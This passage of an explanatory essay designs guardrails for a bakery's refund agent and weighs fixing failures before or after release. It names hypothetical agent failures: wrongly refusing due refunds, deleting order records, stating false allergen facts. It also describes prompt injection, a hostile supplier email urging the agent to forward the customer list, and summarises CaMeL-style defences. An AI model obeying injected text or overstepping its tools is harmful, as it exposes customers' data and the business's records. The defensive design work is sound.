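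### Limits for one refund agent

The bakery's refund agent needs much simpler limits. Take the $48 cake that arrived two days late and qualified for a refund of half its price. The model can request a refund only in this form:

```
refund(order_item, reason)    # reason: late, damaged or missing
```

The tool is narrow because it does one job, and typed because ordinary code rejects any value of the wrong kind. It has no field for an amount or a bank account. Code identifies the customer from her login and checks that the cake was hers, that it was late and that nobody has already refunded it. The code then calculates the $24 refund and sends it to the card she paid with. If a customer persuades the model that she deserves $300, the model cannot request that amount.

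The code's payment credential can refund earlier payments but can't delete records or read other customers' messages. Giving a program only the access its job requires is called least privilege. PocketOS's token gave more access than its job required.

If the refund is above $30, a clerk has to approve it. The clerk sees the order, the amount and the card, and the approval works once, only for those values. If any of them changes, a clerk has to approve the refund again. A "yes" typed into the conversation doesn't count, because the model could apply it to something else.

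Payment services sometimes pay a refund but fail to report it. The code therefore gives each refund a fixed identifier and reuses it if the request has to be repeated, so the payment service recognises the repeat and doesn't pay again. The money leaves the bakery's account only in the evening, so a clerk can cancel a mistaken refund during the day. The harness records every request and its outcome in a log that the agent can't edit.

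| Measure | Failure it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, typed tool | The model makes up an amount or sends money to another account | Unusual refunds need a person or a new tool |
| Least privilege | A confused agent deletes the order records | More credentials to create and keep track of |
| Authorisation in code | A customer talks the agent into refunding someone else's cake | The policy has to be exact, and the code has to change with it |
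| Spending cap | One repeated mistake empties the account | Genuine refunds stop on a bad day |
| Approval of the exact action | A clerk approves $45 and the agent pays $450 | Clerks' time, and a habit of approving without reading |
| Safe retries | A customer gets the same refund twice | A genuine second refund for one cake needs a clerk |
| Reversible writes | A wrong payment or deletion becomes permanent at once | Customers wait longer, and deleted data stays in storage |
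| Isolation | A test pays out real money | A second system to maintain, which never quite matches the live one |
| Logs | A fault goes on for weeks because nobody can trace it | Storage, privacy risks and somebody's time to read them |

The $30 limit needs a daily cap as well, because an agent could wrongly pay $30 to each of 500 people, costing the bakery $15,000, without exceeding the limit. A cap of $400 a day restricts how much the bakery can lose in a day. But if a van breaks down and 40 of these cakes arrive late, the agent can pay only 16 customers before it reaches the cap, and clerks have to deal with the other 24.

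Approvals also stop working when there are too many of them, as happened with the three developers who switched theirs off. The bakery should therefore require approval only for rare and expensive actions, and use delays and caps for the rest.

Unit tests can check every measure in the table except the log, so a coding agent could build most of this system in the usual way. The people at the bakery still have to choose the limits. They also still need their evals, because none of these measures would stop the bakery's agent from misreading "a bit late".

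### Text that contains instructions

The bakery might later give an agent access to its email so that staff can ask it to arrange deliveries. This creates a risk of prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in text from an outsider. For example, an email that appears to come from a flour supplier might tell the agent to forward the customer list. The model receives the staff member's request and the email as text in the same input, and training it to ignore the wrong instructions doesn't always work.

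*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes six designs that limit what an agent can do once it has read text from an untrusted source. In the strictest, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. In a looser one, the agent fixes its list of steps before it reads any outside text. A hostile email can then affect what a reply says, but it can't add a new step such as forwarding a file. Both designs make the agent less flexible, and an agent with a fixed plan can't respond well to something unexpected in an email.

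*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea further with CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. Suppose a clerk asks the agent to send a driver the delivery time from the supplier's last email.

1. One model reads only the clerk's request and writes a short program: find the email, extract the time, look up the driver's address and send the time there.
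2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the time.
3. Ordinary code runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, the code checks a policy. For example, the customer list must not go to an address that came from an outsider's email.

The supplier's message can't add a step, because the model that wrote the program never received it. The message can still contain a false delivery time, which would then go to the driver. CaMeL also depends on somebody writing sensible policies.

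On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as handling email and bank payments, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task. These results come from 2025 models, so the gap in completed tasks may be different now. The loss seems reasonable for an agent that can send out customers' data. The refund agent may not need CaMeL, since its only payment tool can send money only to the original card.

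### What a team can learn after release

LangChain defends the opposite approach, arguing that for agents "shipping is how you learn, not what you do after learning". It recommends recording every conversation after release, looking for patterns in the failures, changing the prompts and tools, and adding the difficult cases to the tests. The argument is strong where the failure depends on language. The bakery would probably not have thought to test "a bit late" before a customer wrote it, even if it had waited another month to release.

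Engineers have always learned from failures. Salesforce reached its design only after simpler ones failed, and OpenAI's guide advises builders to add guardrails as real failures turn up. A team that tried to prevent every imaginable problem before release might build many unnecessary guardrails and still miss an important one.

But LangChain's method requires the team to survive the failure, notice it and fix it. Suppose the bakery's agent handles 2,000 requests a year and wrongly refuses 5% of them, or about two customers a week. If the bakery notices after a month, it can apologise to eight or nine people and pay them roughly $200 in total. It has to look for these cases, since a customer who is refused may simply buy her next cake somewhere else.

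Now suppose each request carries a one in 10,000 chance that the agent deletes all the orders and their backups. The bakery would have an 18% chance of losing everything within a year. It can't realistically run enough tests to rule out a risk that small, and it can't learn safely from live use, because the first failure would wipe out its records. The practical solution is to withhold the permission to delete, so that this risk no longer depends on the model's error rate.

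| Failure of the refund agent | When to deal with it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a refund because the cake was only "a bit late" | In use, with checks on a sample of refusals | Small loss, and a clerk can still pay |
| Sounds curt to an upset customer | In use | Hard to foresee, and an apology usually repairs it |
| Pays the same refund twice | Before release | A known problem with a cheap solution |
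| Shows one customer another's address | Before release | Nobody can take the information back |
| Deletes the orders and backups | Before release | One failure could close the bakery |
| Says a cake contains no nuts when it does | Before release | A customer could die |

The nut allergy is the hardest of these failures to prevent, because no permission setting can stop a model from writing a false sentence. Instead of letting the model answer questions about ingredients, the bakery can use code to send the customer the official list for that cake or pass the question to a person. This works only if the agent detects that the question is about ingredients, so code should also attach the list to every reply that mentions a product. Customers would find that tedious, and the bakery may decide that an agent shouldn't answer questions about its products at all.

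The claim that guardrails must be designed in therefore holds for severe or irreversible failures that a team can foresee, but not for most misunderstandings, which a team can discover only by watching real conversations. The two approaches also depend on each other, since a bakery can safely learn from its agent's mistakes only if the refund tool already limits how much those mistakes can cost.
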